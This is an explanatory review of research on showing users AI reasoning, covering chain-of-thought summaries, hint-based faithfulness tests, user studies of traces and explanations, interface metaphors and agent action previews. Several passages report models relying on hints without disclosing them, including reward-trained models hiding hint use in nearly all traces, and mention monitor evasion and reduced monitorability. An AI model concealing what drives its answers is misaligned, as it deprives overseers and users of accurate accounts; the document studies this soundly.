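The main American providers do not show users the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary of it, which the newest Claude models return only on request. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that summaries began with Claude 4.

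OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that developers using GPT-5.5 similarly get only summaries of its reasoning, and only if they ask. Google does the same for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for summarizing the reasoning of two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini.

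Some other models provide raw traces. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that the model returns its chain of thought with the answer. OpenAI also released the gpt-oss models, which people can run on their own computers, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to process the models' raw traces.

These documents describe what a developer can obtain, and the developer decides what to show users. Much of the research on raw traces uses DeepSeek's models because their traces are open. A person using Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini is more likely to see a summary or nothing than a raw trace, which limits what we can conclude from that research.

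### Testing whether a trace is faithful

People can't tell from reading a model's written reasoning whether the stated reasons produced the answer. Researchers therefore add something to the question that they expect to change the answer, then check whether it appears in the reasoning.

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers can add something to the prompt, usually a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. In an invented example, 30 out of 100 answers switch to C after the hint is added, but 2 would have switched anyway, so the hint caused 28 switches. If 7 traces mention relying on the hint, the disclosure rate is 7 out of 28, or 25%.

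Early tests used models that had not been specially trained to reason. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, which suggests that on the latter the model could reach its answer without the text.

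*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, some innocent, like the professor's opinion, and others suspicious, such as a claim that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

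How often a model describes a hint's influence depends heavily on the hints and the scoring. Chua and Evans, also in 2025, reported that R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training may therefore have made traces more faithful, though they remained far from complete.

Another 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints, using pairs of reversed questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and wrote a separate justification each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, but 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The hint tests count only cases where a hint had an effect, so a 25% rate of mentioning hints doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary traces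 are false.

Another objection to hint tests is that they are too easy to fail. A hint that gives away the answer requires no working, so the model can use it without mentioning it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) argues that traces are more informative on tasks the model can't solve without writing out the steps. This is a good reason to expect a trace to include the main steps of a difficult calculation, but a weaker reason to expect it to mention a small influence that decides a choice between two hotels.

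Training can also teach a model to rely on something it rarely mentions. In one part of the Anthropic study, models could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. They learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned them in fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces.

Newer work has not removed the concern. Palod and colleagues cite several papers, including two from 2026, as evidence that whether a reasoning trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, but all of these papers come from their own research group. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gives overseers less information about the model's behaviour, a change known as reduced monitorability.

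Information can also be lost when a trace is summarized. A trace might mention the professor's opinion once in several pages, and the summarizing model might leave it out as a minor detail. Users are unlikely to notice what is missing. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones when they saw each answer on its own.

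Whether written reasoning accurately shows how the model reached its answer matters more for some uses than for others. If a user can check every step of a proof, the proof supports the answer however the model found it. But if she wants to know whether a chatbot chose her hotel because of its guess about her income, she needs a faithful account of how it chose, because a sensible list of the hotel's advantages could leave out the guess.

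### Readers who can't check the answer

Palod and colleagues tested how different displays affected people who knew some science but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 had answered half of the problems wrongly. Participants judged whether each of R1's answers was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

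Each person saw one type of display throughout, with 25 people per type. Some saw only R1's answer. Others also saw the raw trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or a dual explanation, which gives reasons for and against the answer.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
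| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only the dual explanation helped people tell the two apart. Their figures fit the first claim for post-hoc explanations but not for traces. Post-hoc explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, although by much less for wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but accepted wrong ones equally often. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as wide as it was for people who saw dual explanations, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly overall.

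The study is also too small to rank the best displays. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so the 7-point difference in wrong acceptances between traces and dual explanations is about as large as its standard error, even before accounting for each person having made several judgements.

The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. With the other displays, it ranged from 40.9% (dual explanations) to 43.9% (post-hoc explanations). Every type of explanation therefore reduced false trust slightly, which contradicts the paper's statement that traces and post-hoc explanations increased it compared with no explanation.

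Other research gives stronger grounds for the general worry. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that people relied more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when it gave explanations, and relied less on incorrect answers when it showed sources. The study used general-knowledge questions and did not test raw traces.

People shown traces accepted answers more often than people shown dual explanations (64.5% compared with 57.3%), which helps when the system is usually right. If the rates in the table carried over to a system that was right 90% of the time, people shown traces would judge about 72% of answers correctly and people shown dual explanations about 66%, though both groups would do better by accepting every answer. Dual explanations are more attractive where the system is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does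 much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### What a dual explanation contains

For the dual explanations, V3 was given the problem and R1's answer and prompted to write up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. For the integral, which R1 had solved correctly, the first half is a short derivation. The second half lists mistakes that could lead to a different result, such as taking one intermediate integral to be −1 instead of 1, which would give option B.

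V3 did not have R1's working, so it could only list mistakes someone might make. That list is useful to a reader who can do the calculation and check each point. Most participants couldn't do the calculation, and may instead have compared how convincing the two halves were. If so, the benefit would depend on V3 writing a stronger case against wrong answers than against right ones.

Palod and colleagues compare the method to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. Si and colleagues tested a similar method on factual claims in 2024. Showing people explanations of why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced their overreliance on the model, but they did not judge the claims significantly more accurately than people who had search results instead.

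Participants in the exam study also said that 83.0% of post-hoc explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72.4% of dual explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. The post-hoc and dual explanations were written by a model that had played no part in finding the answer. A display can therefore make people feel that they understand a process without giving them any information about it.

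People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements of the answer were right less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%, against 66.7%). Palod and colleagues suggest that traces persuade people by resembling a human expert's working. But participants rated the traces after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

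### Flaws in the reasoning

When a model gives a wrong answer, its written reasoning often contains a visible mistake, and one hope for showing the reasoning is that readers will notice it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting mistakes. The study used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. Each scenario came with a model's verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable, along with step-by-step reasoning.

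The researchers had GPT-4V generate sound reasoning and checked it. They left some of it unchanged and introduced one type of flaw into the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one scenario and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

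| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the error and gave a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who missed the flaw and rated either agreement or trust at 5 or more. Missing steps were the hardest to find. If we take the 15.5% of people who reported errors in sound reasoning as the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.7 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. A missing step is harder to find than a contradiction because the reader has no pair of conflicting statements to compare. Park and colleagues also suggest that some readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating, in which case they hadn't really failed.

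Agreement and trust were closely correlated (r = 0.82), and the paper concludes that users often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that flaws mattered mainly to people who noticed them. Contradictions and invented details lowered average ratings of both agreement and trust by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rating for sound reasoning.

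The correlation has less worrying explanations too. Each person gave both ratings, one straight after the other, which may have made them more alike. Moral questions also often have no agreed answer, so someone who shares the model's verdict has some reason to expect to agree with its next one. The experiment doesn't show that agreeing with the verdict made people read less carefully, since they answered the question about errors first, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

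Participants were probably more careful than usual because they had been asked to look for an error. A user who only wants the verdict may find fewer flaws than they did.

Park and colleagues also tested the wording of the reasoning. They wrote hedged, neutral and confident versions, changing words such as "might" to "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged, 47.0% of neutral and 40.5% of confident versions, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so part of the drop may be people reporting fewer errors in reasoning that was correct.

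Park and colleagues then examined ordinary reasoning from six models that can process images, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. Missing steps were the most common flaw, and they are also the flaw readers are worst at finding. Another model can help find them. A checking model caught 31% of missing steps when told to look for errors in general and 90% when told to look specifically for omissions, but with the second instruction it also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

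### Plain steps, plans and subproblems

Designers can also choose how to lay out the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. They generated all the text with OpenAI's GPT-5 and used only problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, so that differences in the answers could not affect the comparison. The 27 problems covered school-level arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that require combining information from several documents.

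The simplest format with visible reasoning showed a sequence of steps. A second showed a plan for solving the problem, then the solution. A third split the problem into ordered subproblems, and a fourth, the template format, showed a general method and then applied it. The majority format showed one of several attempts, with a score for how often the attempts agreed. The last format gave a direct answer.

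Each participant saw some sound reasoning and some in which the researchers had planted one wrong calculation or false premise. They had to pick the faulty step or say there was none.

| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms | Would rely on it (out of 5) | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 22% |
| Majority answer | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 0% |
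| Plan and solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 26% |
| Subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 22% |
| Template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 14% |

People did best on both measures of error-finding with plain steps, which they also found easiest to understand. The format with a plan was the most popular, but people located only 57.1% of its errors. They still rated it second for reliance, so their willingness to rely on a format did not match how well they could find its errors.

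The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they are consistent with just 2 false alarms in 26 cases for plain steps and 5 in 24 for subproblems. The preferences are also close, at 13 and 11 of 50 people (26% and 22%). The difference in finding errors between plain steps and the plan format is much larger and less likely to be chance.

However, the formats did not all contain the same errors. Lim and colleagues could insert clean factual errors only into the subproblem and template formats, so they tested the other formats with only arithmetic and logic errors. This makes the high score for subproblems more impressive, and the low score for templates may partly reflect harder material. Length and wording also varied with the prompt for each format.

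More structure made it slightly easier to see how the reasoning was organized. With the template format, 64% of responses identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, compared with 58% for plain steps and 48% for direct answers. But agreement was low on which step mattered most. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats and was lowest for the template. These figures measure agreement between participants, not accuracy, because the researchers found it hard to define a single right answer.

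### When checkable steps help

The best case for showing a model's reasoning is that it divides one large claim into smaller ones that a reader can check one at a time. Without the steps, she would have to solve the whole problem to check the answer. A single wrong step is enough to reject the argument. She can check the answer this way even if the text doesn't faithfully record how the model found it, provided the steps themselves establish the result.

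Lim and colleagues' result for plain steps is the clearest evidence that readers can use written reasoning to catch a wrong result, at least in short arithmetic and logic problems. The reasoning had about four steps on average, each error was in an identifiable place, and most adults in a university class could do the calculations. The study did not measure whether these readers would have caught the errors just as well by solving the problems themselves, so it doesn't show how much the steps helped.

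Palod and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they then correctly judged whether R1's answer was right.

| Display | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
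| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Dual explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation, which makes sense if they could compare R1's answer with their own. But the first column is unreliable because it may be based on very few judgements. A figure of 61.5%, for example, could mean 8 correct out of 13. People who might have solved the problem with more time did 14 points better with a trace than with the answer alone, and 17 points better with a dual explanation. Checkable steps should help this group most, because they can follow a step that they would have been slow to find.

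Readers who couldn't solve the problem also gained about 12 points from a trace, but they still judged only 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For these readers, a trace is a poor substitute for a measured record of the system's accuracy or for someone who can check the work.

These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, cited by both Palod and colleagues and Lim and colleagues, that explanations help people make better decisions only when they let people verify the answer. Lim and colleagues add, citing Vasconcelos and others, that people verify only when the effort is low enough. Four steps of school arithmetic are easy enough to check, but a raw trace may not be. According to OpenAI's guide, its models' reasoning can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, and much of a long trace may concern approaches that the model later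 abandoned.

Shorter text takes less effort to read but can leave out the steps that need checking. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who might have solved the problem with time, those shown the summary judged 51.8% of answers correctly, about 10 percentage points fewer than those shown the full trace. The groups are small, but missing steps could explain the difference. For the integral, R1's trace and V3's post-hoc explanation both include a proof of the shortcut, while the summary only states that it works, so a reader who doubted it would have no proof to check.

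## The metaphors an interface uses for the system's mind

Chatbots often show written reasoning under the label "thinking". The label encourages users to expect effort, care and an answer that follows from the reasoning, as they would from a person who stops to think. Designers make similar comparisons when they call a system an assistant or a teammate, or give it a dashboard like a car's. Each comparison affects what users think the system will do, whether or not the system works that way.

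### How a metaphor carries expectations

A metaphor transfers meaning from a familiar source to a less familiar target, as Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) explain in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*. In the desktop metaphor, the source is an office desk and the target is how a computer handles documents. Someone who has never used a computer can guess that documents go in folders. She might also wrongly guess that a folder is full after a few hundred pages, but she would discover the mistake when she tried to add more.

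Flemisch and colleagues expect users to start with the metaphor as their mental model and refine it through use. This works well for computer folders, which behave the same way every time. When a system is wrong in one case out of 20, users have few chances to correct a mistaken expectation, and they may never learn which answer was wrong.

A metaphor can also suggest what a system can't do. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an "administrative assistant", which people would expect to know their calendar but not an unusual recipe. A language model with this label may know the recipe but have no access to the calendar.

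### Four comparisons

The table shows what four common metaphors would lead a user to predict. The entries are inferences from the metaphors, not measurements of what users expect.

| Metaphor | Errors | Initiative | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel | A fault shows up as an unusual reading | The system reports, and the user acts | The user's |
| Stream of thought | A mistake shows up as a doubt or a slip in the reasoning | The system considers the problem before answering | Partly the system's, as with a human adviser |
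| Teammate | The system notices when it is struggling and asks for help | It acts unprompted towards a shared goal | Shared |
| Horse | The system avoids obvious dangers but can misjudge a situation | It picks its own path until the user takes over | The rider's |

Viégas and Wattenberg, who proposed dashboards for chatbots, describe how a Tesla's screen can reveal the car's errors. When the car waits at a stop light, the surrounding cars on the screen sometimes flicker or jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the car's model of the road is imperfect. They prefer dials and lights to cartoons because dials remind users that they are dealing with a machine, and because a picture of a creature implies more than the designer knows. But the comparison with a car's instruments can also mislead, because a reading of a chatbot's "honesty" would be much less definite than a fuel gauge's.

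An interface that presents text as the system's stream of thought suggests that users can follow how the system reached its answer and catch mistakes along the way. Sometimes they can, but the text may leave out what determined the answer.

*Horse, Butler or Elevator?* (Strömberg, Pettersson and Ju, 2018) mentions a proposal to treat the driver and an automated car as teammates. One group in the paper's design workshops considered a relay team, in which one runner at a time does all the running. A driver who thought of the car this way would expect it to keep driving until a planned handover, but she might have to take over unexpectedly, when she wasn't looking. The word "teammate" also suggests that the car shares the blame for an accident. Only people and companies can be held responsible, so a driver who thinks the car shares responsibility may check less than she should.

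### Riding a horse through a park

Flemisch and colleagues introduce the horse metaphor with a cyclist who is late for an appointment in an unfamiliar park. She keeps stopping because she can't read her map and steer around people at the same time. A police officer on a horse can look elsewhere because the horse avoids obstacles by itself, and he can feel what it is doing through the reins and the saddle.

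"The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction" proposes that a driver and an automated vehicle communicate much as a rider and horse do, through a control stick that pushes back against the hand. On a "loose rein", the vehicle would choose its path while the driver did something else. With a firmer grip, she would put it on a "tight rein" and steer more directly. If the vehicle were unsure where to go, it would slow down and try to involve her. If it had a good reason to go against her wishes, it should show "transparency of will", so that she could sense how serious the situation was and what the vehicle proposed to do. The stick would therefore convey the vehicle's intention and some of its uncertainty without a screen.

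The horse metaphor gives a fairly realistic idea of who is in charge. A rider can let a horse choose the path without expecting it to know the way to her destination, and Flemisch and colleagues stress that riding takes training and vigilance. The metaphor is less helpful for predicting particular errors. A horse avoids trees because it can see them and a collision would hurt it, but a vehicle may detect a thousand trees and then miss an object that any horse would notice. The metaphor may also be less useful to the many drivers who have never ridden a horse.

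The 2003 paper is a design proposal and reports no test with drivers. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes later prototypes and pilot data for a system based on the metaphor.

In Strömberg and colleagues' workshops, 27 people, mostly in groups with some experience of vehicle interaction, used metaphors to design interfaces for an automated car. Small differences between metaphors led to different divisions of control. The group that chose a horse wanted a car that gave gentle hints when it needed the driver and let her take control easily. A group that chose a guide dog designed a car that used touch to correct a driver who was about to do something unsafe. Another group invented a "Snarky Car" whose steering wheel spun away from a driver who was unfit to drive. One participant said that after a while the metaphor was "holding you back". The workshops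 show more about how metaphors affect designers than about what passengers would expect.

### A toddler and a professional with the same skills

Khadpe and colleagues tested whether changing the metaphor for a system changes how people judge it when its behaviour stays the same. They chose metaphors using the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that people judge one another mainly on warmth (such as good nature and sincerity) and competence (such as intelligence and skill). They collected 50 ratings of each candidate metaphor on both dimensions, then picked one metaphor for each combination of warmth and competence levels.

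| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |
| Low warmth | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |

The first study divided 140 people into five groups. Four groups read that their bot was modelled on one of these characters, and the fifth read no description. Everyone then planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by text chat, comparing options before choosing flights and a hotel. They thought they were talking to an AI, but five trained customer-support workers wrote the replies. The workers didn't know which description each person had read. They kept their replies emotionally neutral, used a fixed database of flights and hotels, and said they didn't have the information when a question went beyond it.

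The researchers measured how competent the system seemed by asking about its usability before and after the chat. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

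People who expected less ended up more willing to use the system and to help it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, in which people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. In the rival assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a better description should produce better ratings. The results for warmth gave some support to assimilation theory. People who read a warm description wanted to cooperate more (4.23, compared with 3.85) and wrote longer messages, but they were not significantly more willing to adopt the system.

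The researchers add that people forgive fewer mistakes from a system they expect to be competent. Usability ratings rose after the chat in both groups, by 1.61 points with the low-competence metaphors and 0.48 with the others, so they don't clearly support this claim. The second group seems to have been less pleasantly surprised than the first, rather than disappointed.

A second study used five metaphors that implied increasing competence, with about 20 people for each. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional, but every significant difference involved the toddler. The desire to cooperate was lowest for the "middle schooler" (3.52), which doesn't fit a steady decline as competence rises. The toddler metaphor may have had an effect of its own, perhaps because it is such an odd comparison for a travel agent.

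Low expectations can also make people less interested in trying a system. In a third study, 80 people read a description without using the system. Their interest in trying it averaged 3.35 out of 5 for the professional metaphor and 1.63 for the toddler metaphor. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent metaphor and then lowering their expectations once the conversation starts, for instance by having the bot introduce itself as a trainee. This might increase adoption, but it means choosing descriptions for their effect on users. For trust to be calibrated, the descriptions would have to match how well the system works.

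These studies show that people's willingness to use a system can change a great deal even when its performance stays the same. They can't show which description produced the best-calibrated trust, because the quality of the replies never varied and the researchers measured neither trust nor reliance.

The result also dates from 2020, when many people knew chatbots mainly as limited customer-service tools. A one-line description might have less effect on people who now use a language model every day, because they can rely on their own experience. *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (2024) found that people trusted human metaphors more than non-human ones when the researchers combined its health and finance tasks (p = .019). The difference was not significant for either task alone, and the experiment compared human with non-human metaphors rather than high with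 low competence, so it does not replicate the 2020 result. Researchers could repeat the original design with a current model and include wrong answers, to test whether calling the model a "toddler" makes people check its answers more or only complain less.

### Thoughts that describe good intentions

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested a stream of thought that contained no reasoning about the problem. They point out that commercial chatbots increasingly display statements of values, such as an aim to be supportive, where users might expect the steps towards an answer.

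In one study, 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, about a situation that had upset them. One group saw only the chatbot's advice. The other two first saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds. In the emotionally supportive version, the chatbot wrote that it aimed to validate the user's feelings and respond with empathy. In the expertise version, it wrote that it aimed to rely on evidence and expert knowledge.

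OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these thoughts from a prompt about the chatbot's values and intentions. The advice came from a separate prompt that was identical for all three groups, so the chatbot gave the same kind of advice whether or not it had just promised empathy or expertise.

| | Emotional thoughts | Expertise thoughts | No thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (out of 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
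| Understanding and trust (out of 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (out of 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Desire to use it again (out of 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Compared with showing no thoughts, the emotional version significantly raised ratings of responsiveness and warmth, and the expertise version raised a combined score for understanding and trust. Only one of the four statements behind that score was about trust, while the other three were about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of competence and the desire to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly. The paper's discussion says that the thoughts raised perceived competence, but it bases this on written comments in which some participants called the expertise version competent.

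Only the groups that saw thoughts had to wait an extra five seconds, and this pause may account for part of the effect. Several participants took the wait as a sign that the chatbot was working hard on their problem. Adding a fourth group that saw a five-second animation with no text would show how much the words added.

The thoughts also changed the metaphors people used. Those who saw emotional thoughts were more likely to compare the chatbot to a friend or call it human, while those who saw expertise thoughts compared it to a search engine or a textbook. Some people in both groups were disappointed when the advice that followed was ordinary, and one wrote that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

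A thought written as self-presentation therefore works more like an advertisement than an explanation. Unlike a step in a calculation, which a reader can check, a stated aim to be evidence-based sends her to look for evidence in the advice, which she could do without the statement. Since the advice came from the same prompt, the higher ratings had no basis in how the chatbot produced it. The experiment didn't measure whether participants followed the advice, although some wrote that the thoughts made them more willing to.

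### What people infer from visible capabilities

A list of functions or a short rationale can also be a cue to what kind of mind a system has. Mao, Shi and colleagues tested both with 270 American Reddit users in July 2026, in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026). Participants viewed a post about COVID-19 vaccines beside an AI assistant's panel, which showed either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. Half of the participants also saw a section headed "Why this analysis" that briefly explained the outputs.

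Showing three functions made people think the assistant could do more kinds of things. They also rated the assistant as slightly more intelligent, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .043 before, .172 after). The rationale had almost no effect on perceived intelligence, although 75% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards. Neither feature reliably changed how personlike the assistant seemed or how much people trusted it.

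These results weaken the worry that any sign of ability or reasoning makes people overtrust a system, but the displays were modest. The assistant didn't respond to anything participants did, and participants had no reason to rely on it.

Mao and colleagues divided trust into ability (being competent), integrity (being honest and principled) and benevolence (having the user's interests in mind). People who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three. Among people who found it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more personlike rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably on ability or integrity. This is a correlation between answers in one questionnaire, so believing that the assistant cared about them may instead have led people to describe it as more personlike.

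If the link is causal, humanlike presentation might make people less guarded about whose interests a system serves without changing how accurate they think it is. That would matter for a shopping assistant whose recommendations earn its operator a commission. A single trust score could easily miss the change.

### Whether to say that a system thinks or believes

The case for mental language is that people already know how to use it to predict behaviour. If the air traffic program reports that it believes the headwind is light, the controller can predict that it will tell QF001 to slow down, and that a report of a strong headwind should change its mind. Viégas and Wattenberg add that avoiding such words altogether may be confusing and cumbersome because talking to a chatbot is so much like talking to a person. They also note that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can improve a language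 model's answers, which suggests that comparisons with human minds are sometimes useful.

Critics object that mental language encourages hype, leads to disappointment and helps people avoid responsibility for what their systems do. For example, saying "the program believed the wind was light" can hide that somebody decided how many weather reports the program would use.

Some evidence suggests that mental wording makes a system feel more predictable. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Göldi and Rietsche in which a chatbot displayed a brain icon and statements such as "I believe that the user stated…". People felt more strongly that it had behaved as they expected, but that feeling does not mean they could correctly predict what it would do next.

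Wording that suggests a mind can also make people rely on a system less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, people relied on the system less when it used the first-person hedge "I'm not sure, but…".

Cox and colleagues' experiment shows that stated intentions can raise ratings even when a chatbot produces its advice in the same way. Mao and colleagues cite research by de Visser and colleagues suggesting that trust falls less when a humanlike system becomes less reliable. This is a problem for calibration if people keep trusting a system after it has become worse. But people don't necessarily take mental words literally. Mao and colleagues also cite a study in which training changed how people talked about AI, but not how personlike they said it was or how much they trusted it.

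The evidence that humanlike cues can raise trust even when the system performs no better is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they improve prediction, though most of it consists of ratings. This evidence doesn't justify banning words such as "believes", because their effect depends on what follows them. The controller can check "The program believes the headwind is light" against the latest report, but she has nothing to check "I aim to give you expert guidance" against. The first sentence would be just as useful written as "Estimated headwind: light (70%)", which also shows how sure the program is and doesn't suggest that it understands why the wind matters.

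## Announcing actions before an agent takes them

When an AI agent is about to send a message, edit a file or spend money, the user has to judge the action before its result exists. She has less evidence than the controller, who can compare an estimated headwind with the latest report because the wind is already blowing. Once she can see the result, she may be unable to reverse it.

### One task in four displays

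Suppose a user asks an agent to move a workshop from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent has to pay $40 to rebook the room, update the schedule in a shared file and email the 12 people who have signed up. By mistake, it is going to use last year's mailing list, which has 85 names.

| Display | What she learns | What she can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Plan she can edit | The steps: rebook the room, correct the schedule, email the participants | Everything |
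| Preview of the email | The text and the 85 recipients | The email, but the agent has already paid for the room and changed the file |
| Progress report | The room and schedule are done, and the email has gone to 85 people | Only later steps, such as a reminder |
| Record for undoing | The old and new versions of the file, the booking reference and the recipients | Nothing, but she can restore the file and perhaps cancel the room |

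The plan gives her the most control, but she can't see the mistake in it because "email the participants" is exactly what she asked for. She can see it in the preview because the agent has filled in the recipients by then. Once the agent sends the email, she can only send an apology.

Some agents offer only the last two displays. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reviewed existing agents and found that they typically worked from start to finish and left users to inspect the result. The 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm at points along the way, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

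### Editing the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to supervise an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo in six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could change nothing. Its trust figures are calculated from the study's calibration scores.

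| Task | Plan quality (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. To spot this flaw, people had to remember a formatting rule from the tutorial, which makes it a harsh test of common sense. The trip plan was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People couldn't have caught this error by reading the plan, because the agent had not yet chosen the itinerary. Those who could intervene during execution got a correct trip 22%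 to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't.

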